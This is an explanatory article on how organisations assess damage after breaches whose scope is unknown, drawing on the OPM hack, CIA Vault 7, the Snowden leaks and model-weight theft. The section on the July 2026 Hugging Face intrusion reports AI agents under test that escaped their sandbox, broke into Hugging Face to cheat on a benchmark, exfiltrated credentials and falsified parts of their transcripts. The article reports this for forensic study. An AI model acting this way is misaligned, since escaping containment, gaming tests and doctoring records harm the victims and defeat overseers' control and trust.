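# Damage assessments after security compromises whose extent cannot be determined

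## What a damage assessment is and what it must establish

A damage assessment is a formal estimate of the harm caused by a loss of protected information, with recommendations for limiting it. Intelligence agencies prepare them after espionage and leaks, and companies do similar work after the theft of a trade secret. The job is easiest when the owner knows what went missing, for instance because a spy has confessed and listed the documents. Often the owner knows much less. An administrator finds an intruder's software on a server, or a login nobody can account for, and the surviving records do not show what, if anything, was taken. The organisation still has to act, and may have to change its codes, pull people out of danger, warn its partners or redesign a product. If the intruder took nothing, much of that money and time will have been wasted.

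### What the American rules require

US intelligence agencies are governed by Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. The directive dates from 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notice *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The directive requires an assessment after any "actual or suspected" compromise of classified intelligence that may damage national security, so an agency cannot wait for proof before starting one. A compromise is the exposure of protected information to someone not authorised to have it, whether or not that person used it.

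Older rules were narrower. The Department of Defense's *Damage Assessments* (1991) already defined a compromise as a "known or suspected exposure", but it covered only espionage and treated the assessment as a long study that normally followed a prosecution. The Federal Register notice *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) states that ODNI's assessments are not limited to espionage or crimes.

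The deadlines Congress added in December 2023 treat suspected and proven compromises differently. Under the U.S. Code, the Director has seven days to notify the congressional intelligence committees of an actual or potential significant compromise. The notice must summarise what the compromise revealed or may have revealed and include an initial appraisal of the damage. If the compromise is actual, an assessment under Directive 732 must also begin within those seven days, with a briefing to the committees within 30 days of the start and another every 90 days until the work ends. These deadlines apply even when an agency can prove an exposure but not its extent. If the agency only suspects an exposure, the directive still requires an assessment, but without a deadline.

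Directive 732 lists ten things that an assessment must contain. Assessors must establish which information the compromise exposed, including the sources, methods, equipment and programmes it concerned, how the exposure happened, and whether a foreign service was involved. They must then evaluate the impact by considering how highly classified the information was, how much of it there was, how long the exposure lasted, how many organisations had an interest in it, and the life cycle of the systems involved. (A secret about a radar due for retirement next year is less useful to an enemy than the same secret about a new one.) From this they estimate the "actual or potential damage" to national security. They must also assess how likely the information is to spread further, perhaps to another hostile government, and where damage will grow if nobody acts. Finally, they must identify the weaknesses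 that allowed the compromise, recommend ways to prevent another, and summarise their findings for use in later cases.

Assessors who do not know the scope of a loss (what the intruder took, from where, over what period, and who the intruder was) can complete only part of this list. They can usually find the weak password or the unguarded server, but they cannot evaluate an amount that nobody recorded, and the directive gives no method for estimating it. The phrase "actual or potential damage" permits an estimate but does not specify how cautious it should be, and much of the disagreement over particular assessments is about this question.

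### Equity reviews and criminal cases

An equity review is a preliminary inventory of what information may have been lost, where it originated, which departments have a stake in it (an "equity", in the agencies' terminology) and which operations its loss could affect. Directive 732 distinguishes this review from a damage assessment, and the review includes no analysis or recommendations.

Deciding whose information was compromised can be difficult. In *Draft Guidelines for the Preparation of Damage Assessments* (1983), its comments on an earlier set of guidelines, the National Security Agency (NSA) objected to assigning the assessment to whichever agency had originated the compromised information. It pointed out that a message from a military headquarters might rest on material from a national-level agency, and it wanted the agency that had first classified the material to do the assessment.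 Under Directive 732, the head of an agency assesses a loss that affects only that agency, and a loss that affects several agencies requires a joint assessment. An ODNI job notice describes a Damage Assessment Office, within the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, that leads the joint assessments and oversees equity reviews.

A criminal investigation also has a different purpose from a damage assessment. A prosecutor must prove a charge against a particular person, and a handful of documents may be enough for that. The assessor wants a full list of what was compromised, even if no one is ever charged. Both need the same witnesses and records, so each can get in the other's way. Directive 732 requires only that an assessment not "unduly interfere" with a criminal case. FAS's *Intelligence Policy on Unauthorized Disclosures (2002)* (2008) reported that an earlier directive, issued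 by the Director of Central Intelligence in 2002, went further and advised officials not to prepare a damage assessment of a leak when a prosecution was in prospect. FAS inferred that an accurate assessment might not always help the prosecution, but the Department of Defense's 1991 instruction gives a more ordinary reason for caution, which is that assessors might hamper investigators.

The same instruction did not allow this waiting to delay "damage control", its term for the steps an organisation takes to limit a loss as soon as it discovers one. For example, an organisation can change a stolen password without knowing what the thief read.

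### From access to harm

News of a breach often conflates several facts that need separate evidence. Access means the intruder could reach the data. Exfiltration means the intruder copied it out. Possession means the intruder or a later recipient still holds the copy, and use means the holder gained something from it. Harm is the loss the owner suffers. It often follows from use, but it can occur without it. An agency that withdraws an informer because a list of names may have leaked has suffered harm even if nobody copied the list.

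Suppose that a company making turbine blades discovers in March that a stranger has been using an engineer's account. The file server keeps a record of every file that each account opens, and the record shows that this account opened the blade designs on 14 November, when the engineer was in hospital. Access is certain. But the equipment that measures outgoing traffic keeps its records for only thirty days, so nothing survives from November, and the company cannot tell whether the intruder copied the designs or merely looked at them. Two years later a competitor brings out a blade with the same unusual cooling channels. Now the company has some evidence of use and still has none of exfiltration, since the competitor might have bought a blade and measured it, or hit on the same design independently. (A US congressional committee faced a much larger version of this puzzle in 1999, when its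 Cox Report inferred the theft of American warhead designs partly from China's later weapons.)

The Central Intelligence Agency had to work through the chain more or less backwards, starting with possession. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, announced that it held a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which it called "Vault 7". CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of material in the spring of 2016, about a year before the announcement. The top of that range is almost 190 times the bottom, and the investigators could not narrow it because nobody monitored what users did on the network where the tools were developed.

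They were better able to determine what WikiLeaks held. They judged that it had all the data from two systems it had already published material from, one for storing source code and one for sharing documents. They judged with moderate confidence that it did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the finished versions of the tools, because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to exploit.

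That last point is weaker than it looks, because WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive, and an organisation holding material back would look, for a while, much like one with nothing more to release. Moderate confidence seems about right, and the task force described its own account of scope and timing as "educated assumptions".

### Why the scope stays unknown

Missing records are the most common difficulty, or at least the one that investigators mention most. Sometimes the organisation never made any, as on the CIA's development network, and sometimes it deleted them on schedule. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days before discovery and used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, which is a program that gives an intruder a hidden way back in. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. By the time such a victim starts looking,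 its logs from the first ten months are gone, including the record of how the intruder got in. Similar gaps shaped the response to the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), discovered in 2015.

Logs can also exist where the first investigators do not look. In November 2025 a website configuration error, not a hack, made a forecast by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) available online before the government had presented its budget. A rapid inquiry counted 43 downloads. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, then examined fuller logs, and its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) raised the count to at least 24,701. The first count was several hundred times too low because the missing downloads had gone through a separate company that stored copies of the site's pages, not because anyone had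 tried to hide them. The OBR had no contract with that company and had to request the logs through its web host. Even then the NCSC could not rule out early access to forecasts from before March 2025, because no logs more than twelve months old were available.

Other logs survive but don't record what the assessment needs. A list of logins shows who could reach a file, but not whether someone copied it to a portable drive or photographed the screen. The CIA's network had no effective controls on removable drives. Its users also shared administrator passwords, so even a perfect list of logins would often have pointed to an account that several people used.

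Some intruders deliberately leave little evidence. An intruder with administrator rights can delete the logs, though this may be unnecessary on a network device. Google Cloud describes attackers running malicious software in the memory of such devices, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools. Investigators may then struggle even to confirm an intrusion.

A suspect can fill some of these gaps by talking. According to the Federal Register notice, ODNI's files for damage assessments include transcripts of interviews with people suspected of a compromise, along with polygraph records and psychological profiles. The value of such interviews helps to explain why the Department of Defense preferred in 1991 to assess the damage after the prosecution, and why it made an exception for a suspect who had fled. When a suspect has fled, assessors can start sooner but have less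 information. The best-known case is Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who left the country in 2013 before his disclosures appeared. Assessors also have no chance to question a foreign intelligence service that breaks in from abroad.

Late discovery makes all of this worse, because logs expire and memories fade in the meantime. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days between intrusion and detection in the espionage cases that the security firm investigated in 2025 and in cases of North Korean workers hired under false identities. If those victims kept logs for only 90 days, at least half of them would have lost the records of the intrusion's start before they detected it. The median excludes intrusions that were never detected. The CIA's task force wrote that if a state had taken the hacking tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

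### Model weights

Companies that build advanced AI models now face the same problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they embody most of what the training cost. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights cites a reported $78 million in computing for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that weights are digital files a company can keep in one place, whereas research know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. The files are also very large, up to terabytes, so a copy leaving the network should be easier to notice if someone is measuring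 the traffic. If nobody was, the company is in the same position as the turbine maker. Its own copy is still intact on the server, while the thief can run the stolen one on private machines that the company can't monitor, and may never publish it. The company also can't make the weights secret again. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

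## Setting limits on the loss when logs are missing

Investigators who cannot determine exactly what an intruder took can usually still set a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound is what the evidence proves was taken, such as files found on the intruder's server or a transfer recorded in a log. The upper bound is everything the intruder's credentials could reach during the whole time the intruder may have been inside. For the turbine maker, the lower bound is zero, because the company cannot prove that anyone copied any designs, and the upper bound is every file that the engineer's account could open.

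The upper bound takes more work to set. Investigators start from the earliest date the intruder could have entered, which may be well before the first recorded sign of an intrusion. They list the passwords and accounts the intruder held and add any others those could unlock, since an administrator's password usually gives access to more. Then they list everything the intruder could have reached over the whole period, including files the owner has since deleted.

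Assessors can then start ruling out losses, sometimes by using physical limits. A connection that carries 100 megabits per second can move about 360 gigabytes in eight hours, so an intruder could not have sent a two-terabyte archive over it in that time. The intruder could still have taken the archive on a portable drive. Most exclusions depend on records, and each kind of record misses some activity.

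| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Which account connected, when and from where | Who was using the account, and what they did next |
| File access | Which files an account opened or changed | Whether a copy left the network |
| Network traffic | How much data went where, and when | The contents, if the record holds only totals or the intruder encrypted the data; anything that left on a drive |
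| Backups and disk images | What a machine held on a given date, sometimes including tools the intruder later deleted | Anything that came and went between two backups |
| The intruder's servers | Stolen files, and the commands the intruder sent | Copies the intruder moved elsewhere, and logs the intruder deleted or forged |

The first four mostly lower the upper bound. The intruder's servers are the best place to find evidence that raises the lower bound, because finding a file there proves it was taken. But the owner of the data has no automatic right to search those servers and may not know where they are.

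### The breach of the Office of Personnel Management

When hackers breached OPM, the US government's personnel agency, it held the files from background investigations for security clearances. These files record a person's habits, family relationships and foreign contacts. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee spent a year investigating how the hackers got access to them. Their report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), concluded that the country would never know with complete certainty which documents the attackers took.

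The main reason was that logs were missing from the beginning of the intrusion. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the staff traced the first access to July 2012 and found about 17 months for which investigators had no logs. Officials had previously dated the hack to November 2013, according to Nextgov's *Hacked OPM and Background Check Contractors Lacked Logs, DHS Says*, so the report moved the start back by more than a year, into a period that nobody could reconstruct.

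The staff could establish that, at a minimum, the intruders took manuals and descriptions of OPM's computer systems during those months, along with the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors. The most they could have taken was everything within their reach on the network. Donna Seymour, then OPM's chief information officer, agreed at a hearing that the manuals could serve as a blueprint for attackers, so the confirmed theft made further losses more likely.

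OPM learned of the intrusion in March 2014 and only then began logging the traffic in and out of the system that handled background investigations. Krebs (2016), in *Congressional Report Slams OPM on Data Breach*, describes OPM's decision to watch the intruder rather than expel it at once, a recognised way to learn how far a break-in extends. SecurityWeek reports that on 7 May 2014, while OPM was still watching, a second hacker logged in with credentials stolen from a contractor. OPM removed the first intruder later that month but missed the second, who stayed for almost a year. The House staff thought that the second hacker might have used the stolen manuals, and that the two intrusions were probably connected.

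The second hacker copied background investigation files in July and August 2014. In December the hacker took 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data centre that held them for OPM. On 26 March 2015 the hacker took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. OPM discovered the intrusion in April.

### How the public count changed

In June 2015 OPM announced the theft of the personnel records, and 4.2 million became the public figure. A figure of 18 million soon circulated for the background files. A House Science Committee (2015) hearing paper of 8 July repeated it, from press reports citing the FBI, as an estimate of how many people's information the hackers had taken. But Nextgov had already reported that 18 million was the number of Social Security numbers in the database. The figure therefore counted everything the hackers could reach, whether or not they had copied it.

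On 9 July OPM announced that the theft of the background files affected 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. The new figure was higher than the supposed maximum, which cannot happen with a true upper bound, so the earlier count of the database must have missed people. (The 21.5 million and the 4.2 million overlap, and adding them counts many people twice.)

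OPM's announcement also gave people a way to judge how likely they were to be affected. Anyone who had gone through a background investigation in 2000 or later was "highly likely" to be affected. Anyone investigated before then might be, but it was less likely. This rule works well for warnings because it doesn't require proof that a hacker copied a particular person's file. Someone with relatives abroad can take precautions without waiting for a forensic report. The rule is less useful to an assessor who needs to know which files a foreign service holds.

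OPM also raised its fingerprint count from 1.1 million to 5.6 million in September 2015, after finding archived records that it had not yet analysed. The House report used the higher figure. Fingerprints cannot be replaced, so an undercover officer among the 5.6 million is at risk for the rest of their career.

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected the report in a 21-page memo. He argued that it blamed OPM's officials, particularly Seymour, while neglecting the contractors whose stolen credentials had let the hacker in. In Nextgov's account, he did not challenge the missing months or the number of victims.

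The Washington Post reported in September 2015, citing unnamed current and former officials, that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the U.S. embassy in Beijing as a precaution after the OPM breach. The CIA kept its own personnel files away from OPM, but OPM held files on State Department employees. China could compare those files with a list of the embassy's staff, and a supposed diplomat with no State Department file would look like an intelligence officer. Even an exact upper bound on the files taken would not have accounted for this danger, because an officer could be identified by the lack of a file.

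### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Investigators had far better records of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents, models that can run commands on computers. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The agents got out through a flaw they found in a server that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

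Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from, but said it had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Many of those records came from the attackers' side. The agents had taken over an unsecured program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they directed the attack from there. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this program while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents' logs showed what they had tried, and investigators matched these actions to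 Hugging Face's own logs to help establish which had worked. Most of the attempts failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), so the number of actions is a poor measure of the loss.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent. Investigators found the rest after working out the key. They used an AI model running on Hugging Face's own machines because the commercial models they tried first would not process the attack commands.

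On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the agents' actions in enough detail to distinguish access from exfiltration. The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file of test material. Hugging Face's review found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, and that the only customer records they read concerned search queries.

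The agents had read an internal database, but noze reports that logs of network traffic ruled out a bulk copy of it. OpenAI's report describes large-scale copying from Hugging Face's cloud storage, so that finding does not extend to the rest of the company. Hugging Face also checked its published software against the expected digests, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and found that they matched.

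Later reports changed parts of the account. OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July, and a week later added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. According to noze's summary, the July timeline reported no unauthorised changes to Hugging Face's code. OpenAI's August report describes an agent modifying a private repository and proposing a change, though nobody merged the change into the product and the modified branch was later gone.

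The count of 17,600 actions is a lower bound because Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined OpenAI's records for a limited set of dates. They lacked records of a small fraction of the activity and found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

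It is harder to determine who has copies of the data. The security firm HiddenLayer found Hugging Face's production configuration and credentials for several services in public repositories that the agents had used. Hugging Face can revoke stolen credentials, but it may never learn whether anyone else copied the configuration before the repositories were taken down.

### Common errors

The first mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened. The second OPM hacker used the login of an employee at KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor. KeyPoint's own network had also been breached, and its chief executive told Congress that the company had "seen no evidence of a connection" between the two breaches. A committee aide told Nextgov that this was because KeyPoint had never set up logs, and compared it to a shop with its security camera switched off.

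An empty log is evidence against theft only if the equipment would probably have recorded one. Suppose investigators put the probability of theft at 50 per cent, and their equipment would have recorded nine thefts out of ten. If the log shows nothing, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. If the equipment was off, the log would be empty either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Hugging Face could draw a conclusion from its traffic logs because they were running at the time, while KeyPoint could draw none.

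Organisations also announce the lower bound as if it were the total. OPM's 4.2 million was a fair count of the people in the stolen personnel records but a poor measure of the whole breach. The House Oversight Committee's majority accused OPM of misleading the public about the extent of the damage. Britain's OBR had the same problem with its count of 43 downloads. Legal deadlines for notifying victims add to the pressure to publish a number early. An early number does no harm if the organisation says what the number covers and what still has to be checked. Eight days after OPM announced the figure of 21.5 million, the Congressional Research Service (2015) was still warning that assumptions about the extent of the breach might change.

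The opposite mistake is to report the upper bound as the actual loss, as happened with the 18 million figure and with estimates of what Snowden took.

Finally, a company that finds an intruder wants to wipe the affected machines and get back to work, but wiping them can destroy the evidence of what the intruder did. In April 2015 the security firm CyTech demonstrated a forensic device at OPM, which collected images from the agency's systems. OPM returned the device in August with everything on it deleted. The House Oversight Committee complained that this happened despite an order to preserve evidence, but by the committee's own dates OPM returned the device on 20 August, a day before the order. Still, the committee had been asking OPM for information about CyTech since July, so the agency had reason to keep the data. Some of the images survived because US-CERT, the government's computer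 emergency team, had copies, and committee staff saw a sample in April 2016.

Saving a copy of a machine's data before wiping it avoids most of this problem. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package server when it took the server offline on 5 July 2026, two weeks before it knew of any connection with Hugging Face. Later that month, its staff also saved the files in the agents' outside storage account, including the Hugging Face credentials, before removing them.

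## Counting what an insider took: the Snowden files

The OPM hackers had no legitimate reason to open any file on the agency's network, so every trace of them was evidence of the intrusion. An employee's activity is harder to interpret. A systems administrator who copies ten thousand files in a night may be stealing them or backing them up, and the log entries can look the same in both cases.

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator for a contractor at the NSA's site in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began downloading documents in bulk in July 2012, moved to an analyst's job with wider access in March 2013, and flew to Hong Kong that May. He gave journalists an archive of documents, and they published the first article based on it on 5 June. Officials and journalists have since given figures for the Snowden documents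 that range from about 9,000 to nearly 1.9 million, mostly because they were counting different things.

### What the NSA's records showed

Snowden's job included moving large amounts of data between servers, and the committee found that this was why his copying set off no alarms for unusual traffic. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that he was using far more storage than most employees and asked what he was doing, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties.

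He also went well beyond those duties, searching colleagues' drives and obtaining several colleagues' credentials, so some of his activity took place under other people's names. Mazzetti and Schmidt (2013), in *Officials Say U.S. May Never Know Extent of Snowden's Leaks*, reported that the Hawaii site lacked the up-to-date software that other NSA sites used to monitor where employees went on the network. Much of the material was also open to anyone with a high-level clearance, so Snowden often had no barrier to get past and left no trail of failed attempts.

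The NSA logged a good deal, and its investigators later reconstructed Snowden's methods. But he first gathered documents in his own storage space inside the network and later copied documents out of it. Evidence that he gathered a particular document does not prove that he copied it out. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, conceded in 2013 that "we don't have an accurate way of counting" what Snowden took (quoted in Newsweek, 2014).

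Alexander had claimed that summer that the NSA could audit its people's actions "100%". Techdirt's *US Still Can't Figure Out What Snowden Took* (2013) contrasted that claim with the agency's uncertainty. He was defending the NSA's surveillance programmes, and he mentioned a database of phone records that only 35 analysts could search. An agency can audit a small database closely and still know little about what its administrators copy, but few people in his audience would have guessed that he meant only the database.

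Officials sometimes learned that a document had been taken when a reporter called about it. Mazzetti and Schmidt write that the State Department had little time to warn foreign leaders before the articles came out. The calls helped assessors because each one added a document to the lower bound on what Snowden took.

### What each figure counted

The best-known figure is 1.5 million documents. The committee wrote that Snowden "removed" that many from two classified networks, the NSA's internal one and another that serves the whole intelligence community. It called the figure an estimate in its press release, and used both "more than" and "nearly" 1.5 million in its review. Senior intelligence officials had been less definite about what he took. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received archives from Snowden, quotes Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as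 saying "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. He quotes Alexander as saying that the NSA could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded".

"Touched" is imprecise. *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), from the national security blog emptywheel, quotes the reporter Charlie Savage, who describes the touched files as essentially those indexed by a search program that Snowden used on the NSA's servers. The committee describes tools that downloaded every page on a list, whatever its subject. In both accounts, software touched most of the files. If it touched 1.5 million documents between July 2012 and May 2013, the average would be about 4,800 a day. The committee thought that even Snowden probably didn't know everything he had.

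Snowden downloaded 374,000 blank documents from an Army system for processing messages. The figure of 1.5 million excludes them, and including them brings the total to nearly 1.9 million. Excluding them is sensible in a damage assessment because they reveal nothing.

An earlier official estimate, which Newsweek traces to a December 2013 television programme, was 1.77 million. By June 2014 it had fallen to about 1.5 million. *Snowden's impact being reassessed*, a column by David Ignatius in the Lawrence Journal-World, reports an explanation from James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence. Clapper said Snowden had apparently been unable to download many of the files he viewed. Officials had pieced together a replica of the secret files as they stood at the time, which gave them a better idea of what Snowden could have copied. Removing the blank documents cannot fully explain the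 drop, since the estimate fell by only about 270,000.

Other figures count the documents that Snowden gave to journalists. Reuters (2013) reported that on 31 October Alexander put these at between 50,000 and 200,000. About two weeks later, NPR (2013) reported what appears to be the same remark as an estimate of what Snowden "may have taken" from Hawaii. Anyone relying on the NPR version would have thought that Snowden took at most 200,000 documents in total, and then that the estimate had grown almost ninefold by December.

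The figure of 58,000 documents has the firmest evidence, because in this case investigators had a copy of the files to count. In August 2013 British police stopped David Miranda, the husband of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, at Heathrow airport and took encrypted storage devices from him. The High Court's judgment in *Miranda v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014) cites a witness statement by Oliver Robbins, a deputy national security adviser, that one external hard drive held approximately 58,000 highly classified UK intelligence documents. Miranda had been carrying the password to one of the encrypted files on a piece of paper, according to Press Gazette's *High Court told Miranda was carrying 58000 highly classified UK intelligence documents*, and officials were still trying to open the rest.

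The 58,000 figure is therefore a lower bound on what the journalists held. It covers only British documents on one drive, but is easy to mistake for the size of the whole archive. James and Holden (2013), in *British editor tells parliament Snowden data is secure*, quote the Guardian's editor, Alan Rusbridger, as saying that his newspaper had seen "58,000 plus" documents and published 26.

In 2018 Greenwald gave a much lower number, saying that Snowden had handed the journalists some 9,000 to 10,000 secret documents, according to Riechmann in *Costs of Snowden leak still mounting 5 years later*. That is hard to reconcile with the 58,000 documents on a drive that Greenwald's husband was bringing home to him. Perhaps Greenwald was counting only part of the archive, such as the American documents.

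Far fewer documents have been published. A senior official told Ignatius in June 2014 that news organisations had published about 300, often with parts blacked out. The committee wrote that by 19 August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500. The exact number is still classified.

| Documents | Date of figure | What it counts | Basis |
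|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 million | December 2013 | Touched | Early official estimate |
| About 1.5 million | From June 2014 | Touched and probably copied, without 374,000 blanks | Official reconstruction of the files |
| 50,000 to 200,000 | October 2013 | Handed to reporters | Estimate by the NSA's director |
| About 200,000 | June 2014 | Handed to the media but not published | Official belief |
| About 58,000 | August 2013 | British documents on one drive | Officials' examination of the drive |
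| 9,000 to 10,000 | June 2018 | Handed to journalists | Greenwald's statement |
| About 300 | June 2014 | Published | Official count |
| Fewer than 1,500 | August 2016 | Published or referred to in the press | Official count |

No figure in the table is a proven count of what Snowden copied out of the network. The 1.5 million figure is the closest to an upper bound, but the true number could be higher if he opened files under other people's names and investigators missed some of them.

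### Two official reviews

The US government never settled on one way of assessing the damage. The Department of Defense reviewed all 1.5 million documents to find what the committee called "the maximum extent of the possible damage". This worst-case approach treats everything an adversary could have taken as taken and usable. It required an enormous amount of work. A defence official told the committee in January 2014 that the documents, if printed, would make a pile more than three miles high.

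The department's task force finished an initial assessment in December 2013, and the department was still producing quarterly reports in late 2015. By June 2016 it had identified 13 issues, eight of them to do with military capabilities. Censors have blacked out the details. The committee warned that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information about these eight. Commanders can learn from such a review which capabilities to worry about, but not whether an enemy knows about any of them.

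In the early months, officials who did not know what Snowden had taken assumed he might have compromised the networks that carry the military's orders. By the time Clapper spoke to Ignatius, they thought this worst-case assumption had probably been too extreme.

The intelligence agencies were more selective. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads joint damage assessments, sorted the documents into three tiers. Tier One contained everything that the media had disclosed, in whole or in part. Tier Two contained unpublished documents that forensic evidence suggested Snowden had collected along with the published ones, presumably because a tool that copied one document from a folder would have copied the others too. Officials believed that the media also had these documents, and in June 2014 they estimated that there were 200,000 of them. Tier Three contained the remaining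 documents that Snowden had accessed, about 1.5 million at that date, and officials did not know where those were.

The center assessed the published documents in instalments. Its assessment for August to December 2014 is dated December 2015, and the one for January to August 2015 is dated April 2016. In late May 2016 this work was still going on, and the agencies had no plan to assess the other two tiers.

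The committee objected that an assessment limited to published documents "cannot be considered a complete accounting" of the damage. It also complained that the center had left out Snowden's background and motive, whether he was a foreign agent, and recommendations for better security, all of which earlier assessments of unauthorised disclosures had included. It cited as an example the assessment of Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. The complaint has some merit, because Directive 732 requires assessors to establish whether a foreign service was involved and to recommend ways of preventing another loss.

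The objection about completeness is stronger for Tier Two than for Tier Three. Nobody could show that Snowden had copied most of the Tier Three documents, and there is no damage to assess from any he did not copy. But the agencies believed that journalists had the Tier Two documents on computers that the NSA did not control. An unpublished document in a newspaper's archive may still reach a foreign intelligence service without any article to alert the assessors. It makes sense to assess published documents first, but it is hard to defend leaving documents out because they have not been published.

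Clapper acknowledged that officials had taken a narrow approach, telling Ignatius in May 2016 that "we've been very conservative in the damage assessment". He added that the United States still could not be certain how much harm the disclosures had done to its intelligence collection. *James Clapper's Latest Effort to Fearmonger About Snowden's Damage* (emptywheel, 2016) quotes the interview critically.

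### Objections to the large number

Snowden says that he copied far less than the government claims and tried to make this easy to check. Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014) quotes an interview in which he told the journalist James Bamford that he had left a trail of digital "bread crumbs" so that investigators could separate the documents he copied from those he had only touched. He said the investigators missed it. In PBS's *Snowden supporters fear Americans will lose interest*, Bamford added that Snowden gave him no total but said it was considerably below 1.7 million.

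The officials who spoke to Mazzetti and Schmidt said almost the opposite, that Snowden had covered his tracks. He may have done both, hiding his activity at the time and leaving clues for later. But nobody outside the government can check whether the clues existed, and Snowden, who faces criminal charges, has an obvious interest in a lower count of the files he took.

In October 2013 Snowden told the New York Times that he had given journalists all the documents he downloaded and kept no copies. If that is true, he copied only as many documents as he handed over, and the total is probably closer to Alexander's range of 50,000 to 200,000 than to 1.5 million. But that December Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's task force on the leak, said he believed Snowden still had access to undisclosed documents, and that an amnesty in exchange for securing them was worth discussing.

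The government has not interviewed Snowden, though doing so might narrow the range a good deal. A senior official told Ignatius that if Snowden "came back and told everything he knows", some accommodation might be possible. The House Intelligence Committee avoided interviewing Snowden and certain others because they might be witnesses at his trial. It relied partly on officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues.

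emptywheel attacks the number from another direction, arguing that the blank documents prove that Snowden downloaded things he never intended to leak. That seems right, but it says little about the damage. A foreign service that obtained a file on a weapon would not care whether Snowden had meant to take it. The blank documents even lend some support to the government's side, because they show that his tools really did copy material indiscriminately, at least into his own storage space.

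The same article also cites Jason Leopold's reporting that the 1.5 million figure dates from a period when the House Intelligence Committee was looking for damaging information about Snowden, and adds that Congress was then trying to give the Department of Defense more money to deal with the leak. These political circumstances are good reasons to distrust the word "stole" in a press release, but they don't explain why officials cut the estimate from 1.77 million, which they probably wouldn't have done if they only wanted the largest number.

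The critics' best argument is that accessing a file is not the same as taking it. The committee's review treats the two as the same when it states that Snowden "stole" 1.5 million documents. The Department of Defense's decision to review the same documents as a precaution is easier to defend, because it didn't require believing that he took them all.

### Whether foreign governments have the files

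Any government can read the published documents. The committee wrote that it was not clear which of the other documents a foreign government held. Time reported that Snowden had told the New York Times there was a "zero percent chance" that Russia or China had received any. He said he could protect the files from Chinese spies because he knew the limits of their abilities. That is a judgement about his own skill, and it cannot cover copies he no longer controlled.

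By August 2014 three groups had copies of the files, according to beSpacific's *Extensive interview of Edward Snowden*, which reproduces part of Bamford's article: First Look Media, the company set up by Greenwald and the filmmaker Laura Poitras; the Guardian, which had passed its copy to the New York Times under pressure from the British government; and Gellman. A foreign intelligence service could have tried to break into any of them.

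The committee's main public evidence about Russia is a June 2016 remark by the deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence and security committee, who said that "Snowden did share intelligence" with the Russian government. The declassified review does not explain how the legislator would have known this, what Snowden shared, or whether it included documents. Snowden could have told Russian officials things from memory. In a heavily redacted passage, the review also refers to contact between Snowden and Russian intelligence after he reached Moscow, but contact alone does not show that he gave them files.

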